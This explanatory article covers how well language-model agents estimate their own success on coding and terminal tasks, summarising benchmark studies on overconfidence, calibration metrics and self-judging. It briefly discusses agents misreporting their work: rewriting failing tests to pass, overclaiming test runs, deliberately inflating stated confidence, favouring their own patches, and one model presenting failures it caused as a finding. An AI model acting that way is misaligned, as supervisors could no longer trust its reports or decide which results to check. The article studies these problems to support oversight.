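# Calibration of confidence and self-prediction in language-model agents

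## What an agent's self-estimate is and how its accuracy is scored

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The idea comes from forecasting. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Researchers now apply the same test to language-model agents, which can forecast whether they will finish a task, what they will do along the way, and what the job will cost. The field is young. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) assembled a core collection of 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and found almost nothing about agents from before 2024.

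An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools such as a file editor, a terminal or a web search. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, which answer questions in conversation. A user gives an agent a whole job, and the agent inspects files, runs commands and changes documents to do it.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a web shop that charges the wrong tax on orders from Norway. The agent searches the code, edits two files, runs tests, gets an error, edits again and finishes by reporting that the bug is gone. The agent's trajectory is the full record of that run, including its reasoning, its actions and their results. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) writes the trajectory as a sequence of pairs $(g_t, o_t)$, where $g_t$ is the text the model generates at step $t$ and $o_t$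 is what the environment returns. Each trajectory has a label $y$, which is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it did not.

The label needs a success criterion set by someone other than the agent. For coding tasks, this is usually a set of tests that the agent does not see. A patch can pass every test and still be so badly written that the project's maintainers would reject it. An estimate of "70% likely to succeed" may therefore be accurate for passing the tests but far too high for being accepted by the maintainers, so its accuracy can't be scored until someone specifies which outcome it refers to.

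### Why anyone wants the estimates

Agents now finish a large share of substantial tasks, but they still fail often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) draws its figures from the company's own researchers and the coding agents they use. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

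These numbers are estimates, but not self-estimates. For an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026) of September 6, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier" to judge whether researchers' tasks had succeeded, and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI has since updated the method. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out two possible causes of the trend: the models got better, and researchers may have got better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

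When a researcher delegates a three-hour task to an agent, the result is about as likely as not to need help. Checking every result would take up much of the time saved, especially since more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had daily peaks averaging at least four agents at once. Someone must therefore decide which results to check. Past success rates help a little. EconoTimes reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so the serving code deserves closer checking. But a researcher with four pieces of serving code can't tell from the 25% rate which one works. An agent's estimate of its success on each task might help identify it.

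### Four kinds of self-estimate

A self-estimate is any prediction or report an agent makes about its own success, actions or resource use. The developer with the tax bug could ask the agent for four different self-estimates.

A user could ask a coding agent how likely its patch is to pass the hidden tests. The agent's answer is an estimate of its probability of success, and running the tests shows whether it succeeded. The user could also ask whether the agent would rewrite a failing test to make it pass if it could not find the bug. This asks the agent to predict its own actions. The same agent may rewrite the test on one attempt and not on the next, so the natural comparison is with how often it does so over many runs. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models behaved in certain ways across nine behavioural evaluations and asked the models to predict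 those rates.

After the run, she could ask whether the agent ran the full test suite. This asks for a report, not a forecast, because the answer is already in the trajectory. Claiming a test run that the trajectory does not contain is overclaiming. Finally, before the run, she could ask how many minutes the fix will take, or how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes and that providers bill for) it will use. This is a forecast of resource use. Because the answer is a quantity, the agent is usually asked for a range, and one common measure is interval coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the range.

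An agent that is good at one of these may be bad at another. For example, it could report its test runs accurately but be unable to tell whether the patch works.

### From knowing an answer to finishing a task

Research on agents' self-estimates grew out of research on question answering. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested two kinds of self-estimate in Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. For P(True), the researchers showed the model an answer it had proposed, with the options "True" and "False", and measured the probability it assigned to "True". For P(IK), short for "I know", the model estimated, before proposing an answer, the probability that it would answer the question correctly.

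The model had to be trained to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. For each question, the team sampled 30 answers and used the fraction that were correct as the training target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of two thirds. They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains, and they settled on a value head, a small extra output attached to the network that produces a number directly.

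Researchers still question whether a model with accurate P(IK) has learned something about itself or only which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability with different training data, and found that each was slightly better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) defines self-knowledge differently, as the ability to recognise questions that have no definite answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe. That ability is useful, but it is weak evidence of whether a given model can answer a question that does have an answer.

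Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, carried P(IK) over to agents as P(IS), the probability "that I succeed":

$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I})$$

Here $t$ is the task, $M$ is the underlying model, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the information available when someone asks for the estimate: the task description alone, a half-finished trajectory, or a completed patch. The first-person "I" is used loosely, because in the experiments one agent did the task and a separate agent running on the same model gave the estimate. Those estimates were far too high.

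An agent that is calibrated about single answers may still misjudge a whole task, because the chance that each step is right does not determine the chance that the task succeeds. Lin and colleagues make this point formally. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, gives each a 95% chance of being right, and is perfectly calibrated on every one. Suppose also that any error makes the task fail. If the errors are independent, the agent finishes $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of its tasks. If they all fall in the same 5% of tasks, it finishes 95%.

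It is unclear what counts as a "right" step, because many routes may lead to a working patch. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore asks the agent for a confidence from 0 to 100 with every action but scores it against the outcome of the whole attempt. The confidence at step $t$ should match the probability that the attempt eventually succeeds, given everything up to that point.

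### Stated numbers, token probabilities and choices

The most direct way to get an estimate is to ask the agent for a number. The main experiments in *Last Step Matters* (2026) collected a confidence value alongside each tool call. One check instead had the model write the value in tags after its reasoning, and another asked for it in a separate call after the step. The overall pattern of results was the same under all three methods. When an agent omits or garbles the number, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* fills in 50%. This is reasonable, but it means that some recorded estimates never came from the agent.

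Token probabilities can provide a confidence estimate without asking the agent for one. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* uses these probabilities from the whole trajectory as one source of a confidence estimate. This requires access to the model's output probabilities, which a customer who rents an agent may not have. Token probabilities also measure how expected each word was in its context, not whether the work is correct, and a wrong fix can consist entirely of expected words. P(True) combines asking with token probabilities, since it is the probability of a token that answers a question about correctness.

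Choices are an indirect source. Offer an agent a task that pays $R$ points for success and costs $L$ points for failure, and let it decline. If the agent maximises expected points, it accepts only when its probability of success $p$ satisfies $pR > (1-p)L$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{L}{R+L}.$$

Suppose an agent can decline a task for a score of zero, and accepts only when it expects to gain. Accepting then implies a confidence above 50% if the reward for success equals the penalty for failure, and above 75% if the penalty is three times the reward. An experimenter can narrow down the agent's confidence by varying the penalty. However, an agent that was rewarded in training for taking on whatever users ask will look confident under this method, whatever probability it would state.

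Having more than one source for an agent's estimate matters most when the estimate turns out wrong. An agent that gives 80% and mostly fails may be mistaken about itself, or it may have produced a lower figure elsewhere, such as in its reasoning, and deliberately reported the higher one to get its work accepted. Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" as an umbrella term for both calibration and non-deceptiveness, among other things, but the two need separate evidence. A score that compares the stated number with the outcome is the same whether the agent was mistaken or misreported its confidence. Showing that it misreported requires a second reading of its confidence that conflicts with the stated one. This also applies to overclaiming, where the trajectory proves the report false but doesn't establish why the agent gave it.

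If the error in an agent's stated confidence is steady, its cause may not matter for choosing which results to check. The cause matters a great deal for correcting the error, however. A supervisor can subtract a steady bias, but an agent that misstates its confidence on purpose might shift its numbers once the supervisor starts correcting them.

### Calibration and discrimination on ten tasks

An agent attempts $N$ tasks. For task $i$, $p_i$ is its stated probability of success and $y_i$ is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The averages are $\bar p$ and $\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the success rate, also called the base rate.

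Overconfidence is the difference between them, in percentage points:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \bar p - \bar y$$

Kaddour and colleagues use this definition. Errors in opposite directions cancel: an agent that is 40 points too high on half its tasks and 40 too low on the rest scores zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents some of that cancelling. It sorts the estimates into bins of similar values, takes the gap between average estimate and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of tasks $n_b$ in it:

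$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

An agent that always gives 50% gets 0.25.

None of these isolates the thing a supervisor with limited time wants, which is for successes to get higher numbers than failures. That property is discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is forbidding but the calculation is easy. Pair every success with every failure, count the pairs in which the success has the higher estimate, count ties as half, and divide by the number of pairs:

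$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\right)$$

with $n_1$ successes and $n_0$ failures. Chance is 0.5 and perfect sorting is 1. Only the order counts, so halving every estimate changes nothing.

Suppose three agents each attempt ten tasks and succeed at three. Agent A estimates an 80% chance of success on every task, and Agent B estimates 30% on every task. Agent C estimates 95% on its three successes and 75% on its seven failures. Each distinct estimate gets its own bin.

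| | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | +50 points | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Agent B | 0 points | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Agent C | +51 points | 0.54 | 1 | 0.39 |

B is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates can't separate successes from failures because it gives its overall success rate as its confidence on every task. All 21 pairs of a success and a failure are therefore ties. A supervisor with time to check seven of the ten results would have to pick at random, and would catch 4.9 of the seven failures on average.

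C is the most overconfident of the three, but its estimates separate successes from failures perfectly. If the same supervisor checks the seven results with the lower estimate, she finds every failure. She has to use the ranking, because if she checked only results below 70%, she would check nothing from C and accept seven failures. Recalibration fixes this by correcting estimates afterwards with a rule fitted to past outcomes. If C's pattern holds, the rule is to read 95% as 100% and 75% as zero. Recalibration can't separate B's successes from its failures, because B gives every result the same 30% and any rule would change them all to the same new number.

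However, B has a better Brier score than C. The standard decomposition of the score is a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating tasks with different success rates, plus a term $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ that depends only on the base rate and is 0.21 here. B scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and C scores 0.39 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.39. C gets the full credit for separating tasks but loses more than that because its estimates are too high. If C were recalibrated, it would score zero. A low Brier score on hard tasks may therefore show little more than that an agent expects to fail.

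Less extreme versions of C exist. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three methods of prompting agents for their confidence. All three gave confidence consistently above the success rate. The numbers were useful for ranking but needed recalibration before they could serve as probabilities. In an older example from Kadavath and colleagues, the largest model learned P(IK) on trivia questions alone and reached an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, with a Brier score of 0.194. Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042. The trivia-trained model's estimates already separated the sums it would get right from those it would get wrong, and most of the error was in the scale of its probabilities. On a test of completing the last word of a passage, the same model did badly at both ranking and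 calibration, with an AUROC of 0.606 and probabilities that were generally too low.

All four measures take the outcomes $y_i$ as given, and for coding agents those mostly come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with automatic checks. Four of them matter most here:

- SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, screened by humans, and a patch succeeds if it passes the project's tests.
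- SWE-bench Pro works the same way with larger changes, on average 107 lines across about four files.
- BigCodeBench consists of 1,140 shorter Python exercises that call on many software libraries.
- Terminal-Bench sets jobs on a command line, such as building a program or configuring a server, and runs tests on the result.

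## Estimating success before, during and after a task

In February 2026 Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempt them. Each run could last about 15 minutes. Separate agents, called assessors, estimated success, each using the same model as the agent doing the task. An assessor could read files, search the code and look through the version history, but it couldn't change or run anything. This kept it from seeing the test results, but it also kept it from running a patch to see if it worked, which most programmers would do first.

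Before the run, an assessor had only the issue description and the repository. After the run, another assessor had the description and the finished patch, already applied to the code, but not the trajectory that led to it. Each gave its estimate as a number from 0 to 100. The table also includes a version of the after-run prompt that told the assessor to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

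| Model and success rate | Estimate | Mean estimate | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | after | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | after, bug-hunting | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | after | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | after, bug-hunting | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
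| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | after | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | after, bug-hunting | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Every mean estimate is at least 20 points above the success rate. All nine Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that an assessor would get by always estimating 50%.

Gemini's after-run estimates look more like yes-or-no verdicts than probabilities. Suppose its assessor had given 100% to 77 patches and 0% to the other 23, and that 22% of the patches in each group worked. The Brier score would be 0.77 × 0.78 + 0.23 × 0.22 = 0.65, and the ECE would be the same. The actual Brier score is 0.65 and the actual ECE is 0.66. The estimates before the run averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task as harder than another.

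The models mostly erred by overestimating their success. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates on failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates on solved tasks were below 30%. A supervisor who used the estimates made after an ordinary review and accepted everything rated 70% or higher would have accepted 72% of the failures.

### Why a finished patch can mislead

For all three models, estimates made before the run had a higher AUROC than those made after it. This is surprising, because an assessor that can see the patch should do better than one that has seen only the task. If an agent solves a task on three attempts out of ten, the best possible forecast before a run is 30%, since nobody can know whether that attempt will be one of the successes. After the run, the outcome is fixed and the repository contains the evidence.

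None of these differences is statistically significant. For GPT, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. With only 100 tasks, an AUROC near 0.6 is uncertain by about 0.12 either way, and narrowing that to 0.04 would take about 900 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that the difference has the same direction in all three models, but this is weak evidence, since three independent differences would agree in direction by chance one time in four. The safer, though still surprising, conclusion is that seeing the patch brought no detectable improvement.

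In one example, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to qutebrowser, a web browser built on Google's Chromium. The assessor that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success. The biggest risk it identified was that the agent would need the exact name of a Chromium setting and had no outside reference to look it up in. The patch failed, but the assessor that saw it had estimated an 82% chance of success, listing what the patch added and finding the logic sound.

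Kaddour and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which the patch draws the assessor's attention to whether the code looks plausible and away from how hard the task is. The qutebrowser case may have a more specific cause. Before the run, the missing name was an open question. Any patch has to contain some name, and a guessed name looks the same in the code as a correct one. An assessor that can't run the code or consult Chromium's documentation would find it hard to tell which it is seeing. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their point, so it can't show how often the same thing happens.

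### Hunting for bugs

If assessors tend to approve patches that look plausible, changing the prompt might help. Kaddour and colleagues told the assessor to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before estimating the chance of success. Reviews then took 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7, and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

On a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, the agent had to make a missing identifier appear in search results. Its patch added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary assessor saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting assessor followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave the field out of the response, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. The bug-hunting prompt doesn't always work this well. In the paper's opening example, the ordinary assessor gave a failed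 patch 92%, and the bug-hunting assessor listed some minor concerns but still gave it 85%.

Bug-hunting improved calibration for all three models, but lower numbers will do that on any set of tasks that agents mostly fail. The prompt could have lowered every estimate by the same amount, which adds no information. Or it could have lowered the estimates on bad patches more than on good ones, which helps a supervisor choose what to check. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared the drop on solved and failed tasks:

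| | Drop on solved tasks | Drop on failed tasks | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt only lowered the assessor's confidence across the board. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more where lower confidence was warranted, though neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The gain for these two models is probably real, but it is not established.

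A uniform drop is something a supervisor can get without paying for a longer review. Platt scaling, a standard method of recalibration, converts a stated estimate $s$ into a corrected probability $q$:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to past outcomes. Applying the curve to GPT's ordinary after-run estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting.

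That 0.01 is less impressive than it looks. When estimates carry little information, the fitted $a$ is close to zero and every corrected probability is close to the success rate, here 35%. Standard fitting also makes the average corrected probability equal the success rate on the tasks used for the fit, so it always removes overconfidence on those tasks. Kaddour and colleagues don't mention testing the curve on separate tasks. The correction keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58. Much like Agent B's estimates in the ten-task example, the corrected estimates are well calibrated but nearly useless for picking out failures. The comparison still shows that the bug-hunting prompt gave GPT's supervisor nothing that a record of past outcomes couldn't. A supervisor without such a record can't fit the curve, so the prompt may be the better option for her.

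Taking the lower of the before-run and after-run estimates improved calibration a little, reducing ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude. Taking the higher estimate gave the best AUROC in the study for both models (0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude), but they were overconfident by 44 and 46 points, respectively. The samples were small, so the AUROC figures could be due to chance.

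Trusting the models when they agreed would have given the wrong answer most of the time. Before the run, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. The timing of the estimates changed along with the prompt, so the prompt may not explain all of the improvement.

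### Larger samples on shorter tasks

In the first experiment of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families each of BigCodeBench's 1,140 exercises and asked how likely the model was to solve it in a single attempt. They then had the model try the exercise in a separate conversation.

All the models overestimated their success, even though they were told that they might have to solve the problem later, that failing would be a very serious mistake, and that they should consider their answer carefully. In a related experiment with paid contracts, every model remained overconfident after a run of tasks on which it could expect to fail half the time.

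Most of the models could tell solvable exercises from unsolvable ones better than chance, but more capable models were not consistently better at this. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general capability, and AUROC seemed to rise. GPT and Llama models showed no trend in either measure. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, the text that some models generate before they answer. With it on, a model can solve a short exercise before giving its forecast, and would then be judging a solution it already had. Switching it off was a sound choice, but it limits how far the results apply to agents, because people who give agents hard work usually leave reasoning on. The team also had no human programmers to compare with the models. They cite work by Cash and colleagues on trivia and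 hand-drawn pictures, where models separated their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did or better.

### Estimates in the middle of a run

A warning halfway through a run would save the cost of the second half. Kaddour and colleagues had assessors read each trajectory up to 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps and estimate whether the agent would succeed. The last column repeats the ordinary review of the finished patch:

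| Model and success rate | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Kaddour and colleagues call the decline "cold feet". Estimates fell during the run on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's mean estimate was 10 points below its success rate, the only case of underconfidence in the study. Its mean estimate must therefore have equaled its success rate at some point between the half and three-quarter marks. Anyone who measured overconfidence at that point would have called the assessor well calibrated, although its AUROC was 0.52 at both marks.

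The falling estimates gave almost no warning of failure, because they fell on successful runs too. The average estimates for solved and failed tasks stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates even dropped slightly further on tasks it went on to solve than on tasks it failed (46 points against 38, p = 0.04). Gemini did better, and its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the next two.

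Barkan and colleagues found the opposite drift. In their third experiment, agents worked on 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a budget of 70 tool calls each. After every call, the agent saw how many calls it had used and had to estimate its chance of resolving the issue. It gave a final estimate after submitting. The team tested ten configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, some with reasoning switched on. They expected estimates to improve as the agents got to know the tasks.

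Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as the work went on. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Just four of the ten configurations, all from OpenAI, separated successes from failures significantly better after submission than after the first tool call. The configurations that used reasoning did about as well as the others or worse.

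For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose early in the run and then fell below its starting value. Confidence initially rose faster on tasks the agent would solve than on tasks it would fail. As a hypothetical example, suppose confidence starts at 70% for both groups. Ten calls later, it is 90% for the future successes and 75% for the future failures, so the groups are easy to distinguish. By the end, confidence in the failures has risen to 89%, and the groups are hard to distinguish. Confidence estimates were therefore most useful partway through the run, well before the end. Several Sonnet models regained some of the lost discrimination when they reviewed the submitted answer.

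Both teams tested Claude models on repairing real code, and in one study confidence rose while in the other it fell. Several differences in method could account for this:

| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the estimate | the working agent, during its own run | a separate assessor that reads the run so far |
| Claude models | Sonnet models up to Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
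| Tasks | 499 from SWE-bench Verified | 100 from SWE-bench Pro |
| Timing | after every tool call | at 25%, 50% and 75% of all steps |
| Runs that end early | the last estimate counts for all later steps | every run is still unfinished |
| Wording | the budget is more than the task needs; accuracy of the estimates is what counts | is the approach sound, and are there signs of confusion? |

The model version is unlikely to be the main cause, because in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment GPT and Gemini also lost confidence. The prompt's wording is a more likely cause. A request to look for signs of confusion resembles the bug-hunting prompt, which lowered after-run estimates by about 12 to 15 points on its own. Barkan and colleagues' prompt reassured the agent that 70 calls were more than it strictly needed, but it also warned that the task might turn out to be impossible, which could have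 lowered confidence.

Some of the disagreement between the studies may also come from comparing unfinished work with finished work. When an agent submitted after 30 calls, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to calls 31 through 70, so their averages for late steps include many agents that had already finished. Kaddour and colleagues set checkpoints at fractions of each run's length, so the work is always unfinished at their 75% mark. Their assessors became more confident again once they saw a complete patch, and Claude's mean estimate rose from 17% to 61%.

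The remaining difference is whether the estimate comes from the agent doing the work or from an assessor reading about it. *Last Step Matters* took its estimates from the working agent and found high confidence mid-run, as Barkan and colleagues did. Halfway through long tasks, mean confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. The ECE was 0.46, equal to the gap between those figures, so there was hardly any underconfidence at any confidence level. The estimates predicted failure poorly until close to the end. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* offers a possible reason: an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it. An outside assessor has made no such commitment, but the confidence of GPT's and Gemini's outside assessors was also high halfway through, at 63% and 80%, so an outside view doesn't guarantee modest estimates. Settling the matter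 would take an experiment that asks the working agent and an assessor the same question at the same step of the same run.

### Evidence from late 2026

The models in these studies are several generations old, and newer agents fail less often. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three more recent models on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 is a large Chinese model with open weights, Qwen3.5-9B is small enough to run on a consumer device, and Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks, and the easier TBLite, which has 100.

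Each model saw only the text of the task and gave the probability that it would complete it. The researchers averaged five such answers per task. They also ran each model up to 32 times on every task, so they could compare the forecast with a success rate, where Kaddour and colleagues had only a single outcome. The mean estimates below are the success rates plus the reported overconfidence:

| Benchmark | Model | Success rate | Mean estimate | Overconfidence |
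|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident on both benchmarks, but on TBLite this was mainly because it succeeded more often. It gave the highest estimates of the three models, though the mean estimates were all within 9 points of each other, while the success rates spanned 31 points. Overconfidence can therefore shrink as models improve at the tasks, even if the way they estimate their success doesn't change.

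On TBLite, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, Tmax-9B 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B 0.40. Predicting each model's overall success rate for every task would score about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24, respectively. GLM-5.2's estimates were slightly worse than this baseline, and the small models' estimates were much worse. About half of GLM-5.2's lead over Tmax-9B comes from its higher success rate.

The estimates responded to difficulty. Between TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B's success rate fell by about 24 points and its mean estimate by about 22. The other two models' estimates also fell by most of the drop in their success rates. All three models could therefore distinguish the harder set of tasks from the text alone, and most of their error was consistent overestimation, which recalibration can remove.

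Some of the overestimate may come from the harness, the software that passes an agent's commands to the computer and returns the results. The confidence prompt mentioned only a terminal environment, but success rates on TBLite varied across four harnesses, from 73% to 84% for GLM-5.2 and from 25% to 43% for Qwen3.5-9B. GLM-5.2's mean estimate of 86% would have been only 2 points too high with its best harness, while Qwen3.5-9B's 80% would still have been 37 points too high.

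Estimates for single tasks could still be badly wrong. On a task that asked for a web service to handle login tokens, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success, but Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts while GLM-5.2 succeeded on 26. On another task, which involved the machine-learning tool MLflow, Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts. When it reviewed those attempts, it judged 31 of them successful. As in the qutebrowser case, the forecast from the task alone was more accurate than the review.

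### Judging one's own work

Suvarna and colleagues tested that kind of review. For each task, they collected 32 attempts by one model, had a judge score each attempt from its log, and checked whether the top-scoring attempt had succeeded. This measures within-task discrimination, the ability to tell which of several attempts at the same task failed. Kaddour and colleagues' AUROC measures between-task discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks failed. An agent can do fairly well between tasks just by recognising hard ones, but picking the best of 32 attempts at one task requires finding the mistakes.

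On TBLite, a random pick from Qwen3.5-9B's attempts at a task succeeded 42% of the time. A perfect judge would have reached 85%, because all the attempts failed on the remaining tasks. When Qwen3.5-9B judged its own attempts, its picks succeeded 54% of the time, closing 28% of the gap between random and perfect selection. GLM-5.2 closed 53% of the gap when judging the same attempts.

The researchers repeated this with attempts by the other two models. On TBLite, the judges got this far from random to perfect:

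| Judge | Qwen3.5-9B's attempts | Tmax-9B's attempts | GLM-5.2's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| Tmax-9B | 31% | 23% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53% | 72% | 74% |

The two small models each judged the other's attempts about as well as their own, and GLM-5.2 judged both models' attempts far better than either did. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 was again the best judge of every set of attempts, but by a smaller margin.

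A judge might also favour its own work. Kaddour and colleagues checked this on 25 tasks by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro assess their own and each other's patches. Both models rated GPT's patches as more likely to succeed. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. GPT also succeeded more often on the full set of 100 tasks, by 13 points, so some of its preference for its own patches may have been justified. The estimates were too high whoever had written the patch, so self-preference can't be the main source of the overconfidence.

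Self-preference could still cause harm when a model must choose between its own work and someone else's. Recalibration can correct a model that overrates all work equally, but not one that ranks its own weaker work above someone else's better work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

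An agent can also misjudge its own work when nobody has asked it for an estimate. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models this way and found that none met the employee standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a pilot experiment in which an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, although its own set-up had caused them.

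### Whose estimate is it?

Kaddour and colleagues' assessors use the same model as the agent they assess but take no part in its run, so "self-estimate" may not be the right name for their estimates.

Before the run, it hardly matters whether the agent or a separate copy of the model forecasts success. Both would be predicting how a model of their kind will do, and the agent hasn't started yet, so it has no experience of the task that the copy lacks.

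Once work begins, the agent can draw on its own reasoning, the commands that failed and the approaches it dropped, which an assessor may not see. A second copy of the model given all of this text, word for word, would be in the same position as the first, because a language model works from the text in front of it. An assessor differs from the agent in how much of that text it gets and what question it is asked. Kaddour and colleagues' after-run assessors saw the patch but not the trajectory. Suvarna and colleagues gave their judges the messages, commands and outputs but not the agent's private reasoning. If an agent wrote in its reasoning that it was guessing the name of a setting, neither kind of assessor could have known.

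*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* uses information that never appears in the text. Its method records the model's internal state, the numbers in its final layer, at the end of each action and averages them over the run, excluding the final submission. A simple statistical classifier, trained on runs with known outcomes, then predicts success from that average. Unlike an assessment by someone who sees only the patch, this prediction draws on the agent's own processing, though the agent doesn't make it. The classifier might find a sign of failure that the agent would never mention when asked.

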